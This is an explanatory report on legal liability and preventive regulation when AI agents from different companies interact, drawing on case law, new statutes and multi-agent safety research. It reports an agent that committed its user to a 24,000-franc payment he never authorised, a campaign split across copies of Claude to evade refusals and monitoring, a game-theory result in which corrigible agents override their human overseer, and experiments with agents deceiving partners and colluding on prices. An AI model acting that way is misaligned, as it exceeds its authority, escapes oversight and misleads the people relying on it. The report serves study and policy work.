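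The law of agency, which decides when one person's acts bind another, raises a different difficulty because it depends on what the person in charge authorised. Yao describes Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the approach but not the payment. Yao compares an agent that strays from its task with an employee on a "frolic", a trip of their own for which the employer is not liable. The victim of a frolic can still sue the employee, but nobody can sue an AI agent, so its victim gets nothing without a good claim against the developer.

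Srinivasan argues that the chain of authorisation breaks altogether once agents delegate to other companies' agents. The chocolate maker authorised X's agent to buy cocoa, but no human at either company chose Y. This is a fair objection to claims based on authority, but it matters less for claims in contract or negligence, where X's responsibility depends on what X promised or how carefully it designed its agent.

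In English law, some duties are non-delegable, which means that whoever owes them stays liable no matter how much of the work they hand to others. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give the example of an NHS Trust, a public hospital body, that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer, though it can seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. The rule would work just as well for a chain of ten agents. But non-delegable duties are rare, and mostly protect people such as patients, employees, prisoners and schoolchildren.

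### Defective products and their components

Makers of defective products are often liable without proof of carelessness. Products contain parts from many suppliers, so the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many US courts follow, includes a rule for components. A component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm.

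This rule tends to clear Y. Its agent returned what its specification promised, although the chocolate maker could argue that an undated price is a design defect. Y also took no part in designing X's agent, which found Y without human direction. A claimant would then turn to whoever assembled the product. Srinivasan doubts that X did, since X never specified which components its agent would use and the assembly happened automatically in real time. A court could reply that X's decision to build an agent that finds components was a design choice like any other. That seems the natural answer, but no court has yet given it.

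None of this would help in the cocoa example, because American product liability law generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law. English product liability law is even narrower. The UKJT thinks the Consumer Protection Act 1987 will apply mainly where AI is built into physical products, though the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing product liability law.

Courts could in theory apply the strict liability that covers dangerous activities. Some members of the Singapore group liked the analogy with *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Others did not want to call AI agents dangerous. Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

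### When several companies are liable for one loss

Suppose the chocolate maker proves that X, Y and Z are all liable because each was careless and contributed to the loss. Under joint and several liability, each party responsible for a single indivisible loss owes all of it, so the chocolate maker can collect the full $9 million from X before the court settles the companies' shares. X can then claim contribution from Y and Z. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 requires the court to set a "just and equitable" share.

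If each company's share is a third, X should recover $3 million from each of the others. If Y has only $200,000, X and Z must cover the missing $2.8 million. Many American states have replaced joint and several liability, for at least some losses, with a rule that each wrongdoer owes only its own share. Under that rule, the chocolate maker would bear the $2.8 million loss. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as medical bills, but not for pain and suffering.

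Harm from interacting agents easily meets the requirement of a single loss, since it is usually impossible to say which part of the $9 million each agent caused. The requirement that each company be liable in the first place is harder to meet. Srinivasan argues that courts would also need records of every handoff between agents to identify each developer's contribution. That is true for claims between the companies, and in states where each company pays only its own share. Where joint and several liability applies, the victim has to prove that a company contributed, but not how much.

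Yao also points to section 876 of the American *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, under which a person is liable for another's wrong after joining in a common design or knowingly giving substantial assistance. This rule could apply to two sellers who agreed to let their pricing agents collude. But X, Y and Z had no common plan, and their agents only did business with each other.

### When nobody can prove which company did it

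Sometimes a victim can show that somebody was careless but not who caused the harm. Courts have relaxed the burden of proof in a few such cases, most famously in California.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Summers could not prove which of them had fired it. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters and held both liable because neither could show that the shot was not his.

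The rule requires that every defendant was careless and that one of them caused the harm. It would fit fairly well a variant of the cocoa case in which Y and Z both carelessly supplied stale prices, X's agent relied on only one company's figure, and its log does not show which. The court could make Y and Z each prove that its own figure was not the one used, and a company with good logs could clear itself. The rule would not help if the chocolate maker could show that Y was careless but had no evidence that Z was. Nor does it fit a failure that only a combination of agents could produce, because no single agent causes it. In Summers, both hunters were also in court, whereas in an open setting the chocolate maker may be unable to identify the company behind one of the agents.

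The same court had gone further in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say which of the doctors and nurses had been careless. The court let him proceed against everyone who had been in charge of him while he was unconscious, and left it to them to explain the injury. The chocolate maker was in a similar position during the four minutes when its money disappeared. But courts have mostly confined *Ybarra* to groups who shared responsibility for one patient or something similar, and X, Y and Z barely knew of one another. When only one system is involved, a court can often infer fault from the accident itself, as when an autonomous car runs a red light, an example the law professor Anat Lior gave Axios. With three systems, a court can infer that something went wrong but not which system was at fault.

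In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Around 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and nobody could say whose pills her mother took. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. It made each company liable for a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless the company could prove that it had not supplied those pills.

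Market-share liability applies only when products are interchangeable and carry the same risk. Most AI agents don't meet these conditions, because two agents built on the same model can have different instructions, tools and permissions, and the danger may come from one particular combination. Price data comes closer to meeting them. If ten companies resell the same weekly cocoa index and no log shows whose copy X's agent used, a supplier with 20% of the market could owe $1.8 million. Even then, a court would have to extend a rule about injured patients to a commercial loss, which few judges would be eager to do.

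England's House of Lords made a comparable exception in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002). Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and scientists could not show which employer's asbestos had caused their cancer. The Lords ruled that workers could establish causation by showing that each employer had materially increased the risk. Judges have kept this exception narrow. When AI agents interact, however, the missing facts are often ones that a company could have recorded, so courts may be less willing to relax the rules of causation than to penalise the company that kept no log.

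### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) concedes that no defendant had yet won by arguing that the AI itself was responsible. It gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. Business groups opposed the bill because they feared it would stop them from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text therefore lets defendants present evidence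 about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

Srinivasan complains that when three companies' agents interact, AB 316 does not specify which company has lost the defence that its AI acted autonomously. The law's wording seems to cover all three, since each developed or used an AI system that allegedly caused the harm. X cannot argue that its agent decided on its own to buy the cocoa. But X can still argue that Y's careless figure caused the loss, Y can argue that X should have checked it, and both can argue that nobody could have foreseen the result.

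### The EU's new product liability directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives victims the strongest tools. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, and manufacturers cannot use contracts to exclude their liability to them.

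Suppose company X sells a household health agent that consults company Y's agent about the dose of a medicine, and a wrong answer injures a user. If X built Y's agent into its product, or presented it as part of the product, Y's agent is a component within X's control. If it is defective, the user can claim the whole loss from either company, because the directive makes them jointly and severally liable.

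If X's agent instead found Y's agent by itself, X could argue that Y's agent was never part of its product. A manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. The user could still sue Y if Y's agent counts as a product. She could also argue that X's agent was defective because it accepted any dose it found. Courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that can be expected to be used with the one in question, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The directive can therefore still apply when agents choose one another at run time, but applying it is harder. It is also unclear which agents count as products, because information alone does not. A published table of doses would not count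 and software that recommends a dose presumably would, but it is not obvious whether an agent that looks up the table would.

The directive also helps claimants when evidence is missing. A court can order the defendant to disclose the evidence it has and to compile it in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, or if the product lacked logging that the law required. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the harm. The directive's examples of such difficulty include having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. But it leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a claimant who sues only X may not be able to use the directive to get Y's logs.

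Manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge at the time. This defence could matter a lot for interacting agents, because it is easier to establish when less is known about how they interact. Member states may restrict the defence for particular products.

The chocolate maker cannot recover its losses under the directive, which compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Neither purely financial loss nor a privacy violation triggers liability by itself, so the people whose files leaked in Alice's case would also have to seek compensation under other laws.

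In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which might have helped victims bringing fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. It covered claims by companies as well as individuals, for any type of loss that national law compensates. France's general rule on fault, for example, does not exclude purely financial loss. The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and the EU has since dropped it, as Mishcon de Reya note. Victims who have only a fault-based claim must still rely on each country's ordinary rules of evidence.

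### Does existing law suffice?

Most of the Singapore group thought that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses the economics of law to reach a similar conclusion. He thinks AI mostly resembles traditional products and calls for targeted refinements to tort law, the law of civil wrongs. He compares causation in AI cases to causation in medical malpractice, where courts have found ways to decide cases even though it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have saved the patient. One refinement he proposes is to class inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which American courts treat more strictly than a design defect.

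Srinivasan objects that the rules lawmakers are now writing assume a human who authorised one particular AI system and a developer whom the victim can identify. Herbosch's main examples include a driver who chooses an autonomous car and a patient who does not know that the hospital uses AI. Both involve a single system, as those rules assume.

Much of this disagreement is about evidence. Srinivasan's main complaint is that records are missing, and two of her three proposed remedies are logs and verifiable identities. The optimists largely accept that proof will be difficult. The Singapore majority expected significant practical problems for claimants, and the UKJT accepts that opaque systems can make it hard to establish what would otherwise have happened. The two sides differ mainly over whether proof is harder than in earlier cases that courts managed to decide. Srinivasan's argument is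 stronger for now when three companies each hold part of the record, except where the new EU directive applies.

Other parts are questions of principle that logging cannot resolve. Courts have yet to decide whether a company assembles a product when its agent picks the parts, and the judges in Quoine split over whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract. If everyone took reasonable care and the agents still caused harm, a negligence claim fails however good the evidence is. The UKJT accepts that where there is no fault and no product claim, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", meaning that the victim bears the loss.

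Courts can reach an answer in nearly all of these cases, as the optimists say, but the answer will often be that the victim recovers little or nothing, and sometimes that will be clear in advance. Courts have long limited claims for purely financial loss because they do not want one careless act to create debts to an unlimited number of strangers. These limits complicate the link that Delaney and colleagues draw between unclear responsibility and weak regulation. Complete logs from X, Y and Z would make it much easier to establish whose stale price cost the chocolate maker $9 million, but an English court would probably still reject its negligence claim against Y.

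## Why preventive rules are hard to write for interactions

A regulator can still try to prevent the next bad purchase despite the obstacles that would defeat the chocolate maker in court, because a preventive rule does not depend on who caused a harm. But the regulator must decide whom the rule binds, what it requires and how to check compliance. For example, a rule on car brakes requires the manufacturer to build cars that stop within a set distance, which an inspector can check on a test track. When agents from several companies interact, the regulator can usually find a party to bind, but it is much harder to specify what that party's agent must do and to check that it complies.

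### Trying to write a rule for the antibiotic shortage

A regulator that wanted to prevent the antibiotic shortage could impose rules on the three developers, the hospital group or the wholesaler, but each controls only its own agent. The developer of the purchasing agent cannot stop a wholesaler's agent from raising prices, and may not know which wholesalers its customers use. The regulator can still set rules for every company's own product, as product regulation normally does.

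The regulator then has to decide what to require. A rule that agents "must not contribute to shortages" states the goal, but an engineer cannot build to it, because the effect of an extra order depends on how other companies' agents respond. Ordering a little extra is prudent if the wholesaler's prices are fixed, but risky if a pricing agent treats every large order as a sign of rising demand. An engineer could cap an agent's orders at 20% above last month's use, which would have slowed the spiral, but the cap would also stop a hospital from buying what it needs in the first week of an epidemic.

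Testing is harder still. Suppose hospitals can choose among 50 purchasing agents, wholesalers among 50 pricing agents, and everyone among 50 alert services. That makes 125,000 possible trios, and an update to any one agent makes the test results for 2,500 of them out of date. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, warns that testing becomes more difficult when agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if a company cannot inspect the other side's system.

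### What the main AI laws require

Lawmakers have had little trouble deciding whom to regulate. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

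The cocoa loss is far too small to count. If trading agents built on frontier models caused a flash crash like the one in 2010, the losses might be large enough, but agents that only buy and sell as instructed do none of the things on the list.

SB 53 accounts for harm with several causes. It excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software", but only if the model "did not materially contribute". If two companies' models both contributed materially to a catastrophe, the exclusion would protect neither developer. So California was able to write the rule even though shares of blame can be unclear. But the law doesn't require developers to look for such combinations. The ten subjects that a framework must address include cybersecurity, outside assessment and the company's internal use of its models, but not interaction with other companies' systems.

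Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents involving their models to the state within 15 days of discovering them. When three companies' agents cause harm together, each developer may see only its own agent's part, which looks unremarkable, and not realise there is anything to report. Members of the public can file reports too, which helps if the victim knows AI agents were involved.

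New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, also bind large frontier developers. New York requires them to publish safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who examines one developer can check whether it kept its promises, but will learn little about how its agents interact with a competitor's agents unless the developer promised to test that.

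The EU's AI Act is more explicit about interactions. It divides duties between deployers and "providers", the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. Most of these duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, and do not apply yet. The provider of such a system will have to monitor it after sale, including, "where relevant", through "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". The provider will also have to explain in the technical documentation how the system interacts with AI systems that are not part of it. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and keep logs, all of which concern their own use of the system.

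Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Under a voluntary code of practice published in 2025, they should consider whether a model tends to collude, miscoordinate or come into conflict with other AI systems. However, the four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, none of which resembles a drug shortage or an overpriced shipment of cocoa.

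The EU has therefore specified who must comply and included interaction in its rules. It has not said what an adequate analysis of interaction would contain, or how a provider should do one when the other systems belong to companies with no duty to share information with it. A provider could comply with a careful two-hundred-page study or with a paragraph saying it found no problems, and a regulator would have no agreed way to test whether the paragraph was true.

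### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

A group of individually safe agents can be unsafe (safety is not compositional), so a regulator cannot rely on testing and approving each agent alone. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives an example. A hacking group used Anthropic's Claude to split a spying campaign into pieces that each looked harmless, and then had other copies of Claude carry them out. As a result, the copies did not refuse, and Anthropic's monitoring did not catch the campaign in time. Responsibility was clear in this case, because the hackers controlled the whole group of agents.

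Safety can also fail to compose when nobody intends any harm. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let humans correct it or switch it off. In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a human to approve or forbid the action, or switch itself off. The human knows the action's true value but sometimes chooses wrongly. Waiting lets the human block a harmful action, but also risks the human blocking a good one. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, it prefers to wait exactly when

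|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*)

Here *μ* is the value the agent expects, *σ*² is the variance of its belief, and *β* measures how error-prone the human is. The agent defers when it is uncertain and the human is reliable.

In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. With *σ* and *β* both equal to 1, an agent on its own defers as long as it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5, so both agents pass. If both campaigns run, they split one budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The first agent then expects these results:

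| First agent's choice | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Switch off | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

The first agent waits only if the second is off. If the second launches, waiting gives the manager a chance to run the second campaign alone, which the first agent expects to be a disaster, so it launches without asking. The second agent reasons the same way. The only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is that both override the manager, although each expects to do worse than if both had waited.

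Once the second campaign is running, the first agent considers only the difference that its own launch makes, which is 0.4 times the gap between the two campaigns' values. The variance of that difference is 0.32, so under the formula the agent would defer only if it expected the difference to be at most 0.16. It expects 0.384, so it does not defer. The example also works with expected values further from the limit of 0.5 than 0.48 is. With the same budget split, both agents launching is a stable outcome whenever each expects its own campaign to earn more than 0.3 and the other's to lose the same amount.

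Any number of corrigible agents remain corrigible as a group if their effects simply add up. A company could try to arrange this, for example by giving each campaign its own budget and audience. But Agrawal and colleagues found that even a small constant bonus or penalty for acting together can break the result, and many other ways of combining effects do too. Their proof covers two agents that move simultaneously and cannot communicate, with one fallible overseer. If the overseer never made mistakes, waiting for its decision would never be the worse choice. The result shows that testing agents individually cannot guarantee that a group accepts correction, but it does not show how often real groups will fail to.

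An earlier version of the paper has an example with separate owners. Two countries each run an AI system that responds to cyberattacks, and each system would wait for human approval if the other were off. In Agrawal and colleagues' payoffs, each country gets 6 if both systems wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by matching the other, so its choice depends on its prediction of what the other will do. A rule that credibly bound both countries to wait would be easy to keep, since neither would gain by breaking it. A rule that bound only one would leave that country with 2 whenever the other's system acted. This supports Critch's view that regulating between countries is the hard part.

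### Experiments on groups of language models

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for group failures in 15 kinds of simulated task. Their clearest result comes from a chain of five agents that chose a medical treatment. The second agent recommended the plan that clinical guidelines supported. The researchers told the third to play a senior doctor who preferred a worse plan. The fourth checked for procedural errors, and the fifth made the final choice. In ten runs, the last two agents ignored the senior doctor and the chain chose correctly every time. In ten more runs, the last two agents' instructions mentioned that the third agent was highly experienced, though authorities might be wrong, and the chain chose the worse plan every time.

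The experiment shows that a single remark in the instructions can disable the agents that were supposed to catch a fault. It does not show good agents producing a bad result, because one agent was faulty by design. A deployer could easily write such a remark, and a developer that tested only the underlying model would never see it. But if one hospital ran all five agents, it could test the whole chain and find the problem in an afternoon. Non-composition therefore matters most when no organisation can test the agents together before customers combine them.

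The pricing experiment is closer to that situation. Three sellers offered identical goods that cost them 10 each to supply. In each of ten rounds, they posted prices and sent each other short messages, and the cheapest seller won the sale. Nobody told them to cooperate. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or above. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also told sellers to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they added a patient, long-term personality. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance. But even one or two collusive runs in five would be a problem for a regulator that had approved each seller after a single clean test.

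In another experiment, on deliberate deception, one drone could see a whole map and had to pass information about it to a second drone. Its instructions were to maximise the team's score first and its own second. It misreported values in all eight runs, and on average 56.2% of its reports were false. It usually understated the value of the best squares and overstated that of middling ones, so that its partner chose the middling ones. A regulator could probably catch this by testing the first drone with a dummy partner, so this failure is less of an obstacle to rules about individual agents.

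The evidence that agents follow a mistaken majority is weaker than it first appears. Seven fast-searching agents and three careful fact-checkers assessed a false news story, and a summarising agent wrongly declared it true in six out of ten runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the summarising agent conformed to the majority, but in four of those six runs, more of the agents' judgments had called the story false than true. The summarising agent was unreliable, but those four runs do not show that the majority misled it.

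### Rules wait for research, and research waits for rules

In a 2020 overview of AI research areas, Critch argued that researchers usually need to make some progress on a technical problem before it is politically possible for governments to demand a solution. Lawmakers want a requirement to look achievable. If the methods for meeting it are ten years away, companies can say that nobody could comply, and some will sincerely believe it. That argument is harder to make once the methods exist, and one company that complies voluntarily can weaken it for the others by showing that compliance is possible.

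This fits the EU's vague duty to analyse interactions. Lawmakers could write "where relevant" without specifying the content, but they could not cite a standard test of how one company's agent behaves with another's, because none existed. Anderson argues that current evaluations still don't measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. In the safety reports that companies publish with new models, he found only some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses.

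Companies that face weak rules or none have less reason to pay for the research that better rules would need, which helps keep the rules weak. This would happen even if responsibility were perfectly clear. If a statute made a company responsible for every trade its agent entered, a regulator would still not know which tests the company should run before selling the agent.

Governments have sometimes required what engineers could not yet do. In 1970, the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut some exhaust pollutants by 90% within about five years, before a practical technology was ready. The deadline slipped, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. Congress could set a specific, testable requirement because inspectors already knew how to measure exhaust. For interacting agents, both the solution and a way to measure compliance are missing, so a similar requirement would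 be much harder to enforce.

People outside the companies can also do the research that regulators need. Huang and colleagues work mostly at universities, and two research fellowships supported Agrawal and colleagues' work. Critch did not expect all multi-agent research to be neglected, because he predicted that by 2030 companies would have strong reasons to train agents to work together. He rated this work 2 out of 10 for reducing existential risk, since he thought its most likely use was to help companies deploy large fleets of interacting machines. He rated research on accountability in machine learning 8 out of 10 and expected it to remain fairly neglected. If he is right, a company could spend heavily on multi-agent research and still produce little that a regulator could use as a test.

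### Guidance for deployers

Singapore's framework mostly tries to limit the damage an unpredictable agent can do. It recommends restricting an agent's tools and permissions, requiring human approval for serious or irreversible actions, introducing agents gradually and monitoring them in use. It also tells organisations to define responsibilities with their outside suppliers. Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026) notes that, where possible, these controls should be built into the system, not just written into the agent's instructions. The medical experiment, in which one remark changed every result, is a good reason to build them in.

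One company in the framework, Dayos, scored each type of IT request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could reverse the mistake, and whether a human could realistically review the request. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent can diagnose the problem but needs an engineer's approval to act. By these criteria, a $45 million purchase would have needed a human's approval. The chocolate maker could have avoided its loss by requiring that approval, without knowing anything about how the agents of X, Y and Z affect one another.

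IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent when many are running, and that reviewers who see too many requests start to approve them without much thought. A more important limit is that the guidance is voluntary and relies on a company's interest in protecting itself. That interest gives the chocolate maker a strong reason to cap its own purchases, but it gives the hospital group much less reason to cap its antibiotic orders for the sake of a clinic it has never dealt with.

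Reid and colleagues wrote their report for the Australian government partly to show where such voluntary measures stop working. For each risk, they identify who can act. In the singular setting, the deploying organisation can act alone, while in the open setting, control depends on public infrastructure and collective action. Some risks, they write, "fall to no existing actor", including problems that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can solve. For these risks, the report describes the gap without recommending a policy.

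Knowing who can act helps more in writing preventive rules than knowing who is to blame. The wholesaler could have stopped the antibiotic spiral by limiting each customer's orders, whether or not a court would have held it responsible. If no existing body can deal with a risk, a legislature could create one or give an existing regulator the power, but it would still need to know what to tell that body to do.

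### Binding whoever controls the shared environment

Regulators may not need to understand every agent if they can bind the organisation that runs the platform where agents interact. A marketplace operator can identify the participants, see all their offers, limit the size of orders and suspend an agent that misbehaves. Financial regulators already place duties of this kind on stock exchanges. Such a rule applies to one clear party, and its requirement can be simple. For example, a rule could require a wholesaler to reserve part of its stock for small customers whenever a shortage alert is active, and an inspector could check this from the wholesaler's sales records.

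One experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that changing the environment can reduce failures even when the agents stay the same. Three agents shared one processor and each needed ten hours on it, but only 20 hours were available at the low price. An agent that finished part of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, the first and third agents tended to promote each other and use up the cheap hours, so the second could not afford to finish. When it cost $80, they usually stopped promoting each other sooner, and fewer runs ended with the second agent unable to finish. The researchers ran only a handful of trials. They also report that warnings against unfair behaviour in the agents' instructions were often not enough unless the environment enforced them.

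The operator still has to choose the right rule, and may not want to. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale earns more when sellers' agents keep prices high. A regulator can require it to look for collusion, but then needs a way to recognise collusion, so part of the testing problem remains. The operator at least has the data to work on this, because it sees every price and trade, while each seller's developer sees only its own agent's side.

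In the open setting, there may be no operator for a rule to bind. If the chocolate maker had bought on an exchange that compared every offer with the current market price, the exchange could have flagged an offer 25% too high. But the seller made its offer directly to X's agent. The bank saw only a valid payment for a matching invoice, and no one else could see the whole transaction.

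## How finance and competition law dealt with interacting algorithms

US stock exchanges block trades at prices too far from the recent average. Regulators introduced this rule after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs made share prices collapse briefly in a way that no single trader's conduct explains. Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement between their owners have been harder to regulate, even though it is obvious who sets each price.

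### What happened on 6 May 2010

Two federal agencies investigated the crash: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market. Their staffs' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), starts with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

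Traders were nervous about Greek government debt that day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect against a fall in shares it owned. It used an algorithm set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) quotes a newspaper summary saying that Barclays had supplied the algorithm and Waddell & Reed had chosen the settings, so even this one sale involved both a developer and a deployer.

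High-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and avoid holding much for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. They soon held about 3,300 and sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, and the extra volume made the selling algorithm speed up. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, an algorithm with these settings sells 9,000 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, it sells 18,000, even though no new buyer has appeared.

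The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Other firms bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, though traders could still place and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

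Many individual shares kept falling. Firms that normally stand ready to buy had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too sharply, and some stayed out while they checked whether the prices were real. The remaining sell orders ran into "stub quotes", unrealistic prices that dealers posted only because they were required to quote a price. Accenture shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46 and at one cent at 2:49. By 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities had gone through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level.

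Waddell & Reed's order was unusually large, but it explains only part of the crash. Its algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. In the same minutes, all long-term sellers together sold more than 80,000, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts as it now sold in 20 minutes. The algorithm also kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising.

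*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of every E-mini account and found that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading stayed the same when prices fell. The firms that switched off their systems were being prudent, but each one left fewer buyers for everyone else. In *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement on the findings, CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded that "there was no one culprit".

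### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of helping to create the conditions for the crash. Sarao had been spoofing, that is, placing orders he planned to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. According to the criminal complaint, reprinted in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, his orders made up 20 to 29% of all standing orders to sell E-minis for more than two hours. That cycle of orders ended at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest part of the fall.

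Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a separate paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, used a millisecond record of E-mini orders to test the accusation. Sarao's orders sat well away from the current price, and imbalances between buy and sell orders that far away had little or no relationship with later prices. They judged it highly unlikely that the spoofing caused the crash. Even if the crash would not have happened without it, they argued, neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen the effect. But even with almost complete records of the orders, they could not rule out that some programs had reacted to Sarao's, because outsiders cannot inspect the algorithms that were trading that day.

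Fortune's *Soon to be extradited flash crash trader faces 350 years in jail* (2016) reported that the British judge who approved Sarao's extradition also doubted the link to the crash, but noted that the day of the crash was only one of 400 trading days in the case. Prosecutors did not need to prove the link, since spoofing is illegal whether or not the market crashes afterwards. Sarao pleaded guilty, and in a settlement announced by the CFTC (2016) he admitted the agency's allegations and agreed to pay more than $38 million. In 2020 he received only a year of home detention because he had helped the government catch other spoofers.

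### Rules that did not wait for a culprit

The SEC and the exchanges started designing new safeguards within two weeks of the crash, when investigators had only preliminary findings. Several of the reforms took effect years before Sarao was publicly linked to the crash.

| Measure | What it does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled trades | Exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 level | After the close on 6 May 2010; clearer rules that September |
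| Single-stock circuit breakers | Paused a share for five minutes if it moved 10% within five minutes | From June 2010 |
| Risk checks at brokers | Brokers must block orders that exceed set limits or look like errors | Proposed January 2010, adopted that November, in force from July 2011 |
| Price bands | Block trades too far from the recent average price, and pause the share if it stays at the limit | Approved 2012, phased in from April 2013 |
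| Consolidated audit trail | Records each order from placement to execution or cancellation, with the customer behind it | Proposed May 2010, adopted 2012, broker reporting from 2020, full customer reporting due in 2024 |

The quickest measures did not require anyone to know who had caused the crash. A trading pause stops everybody, and the rule for cancelling trades depended only on price. The audit trail, the reform that helps most in identifying who caused a crash, took about 14 years. Exchanges and brokers argued about its cost, who should pay for it and how to protect customers' data.

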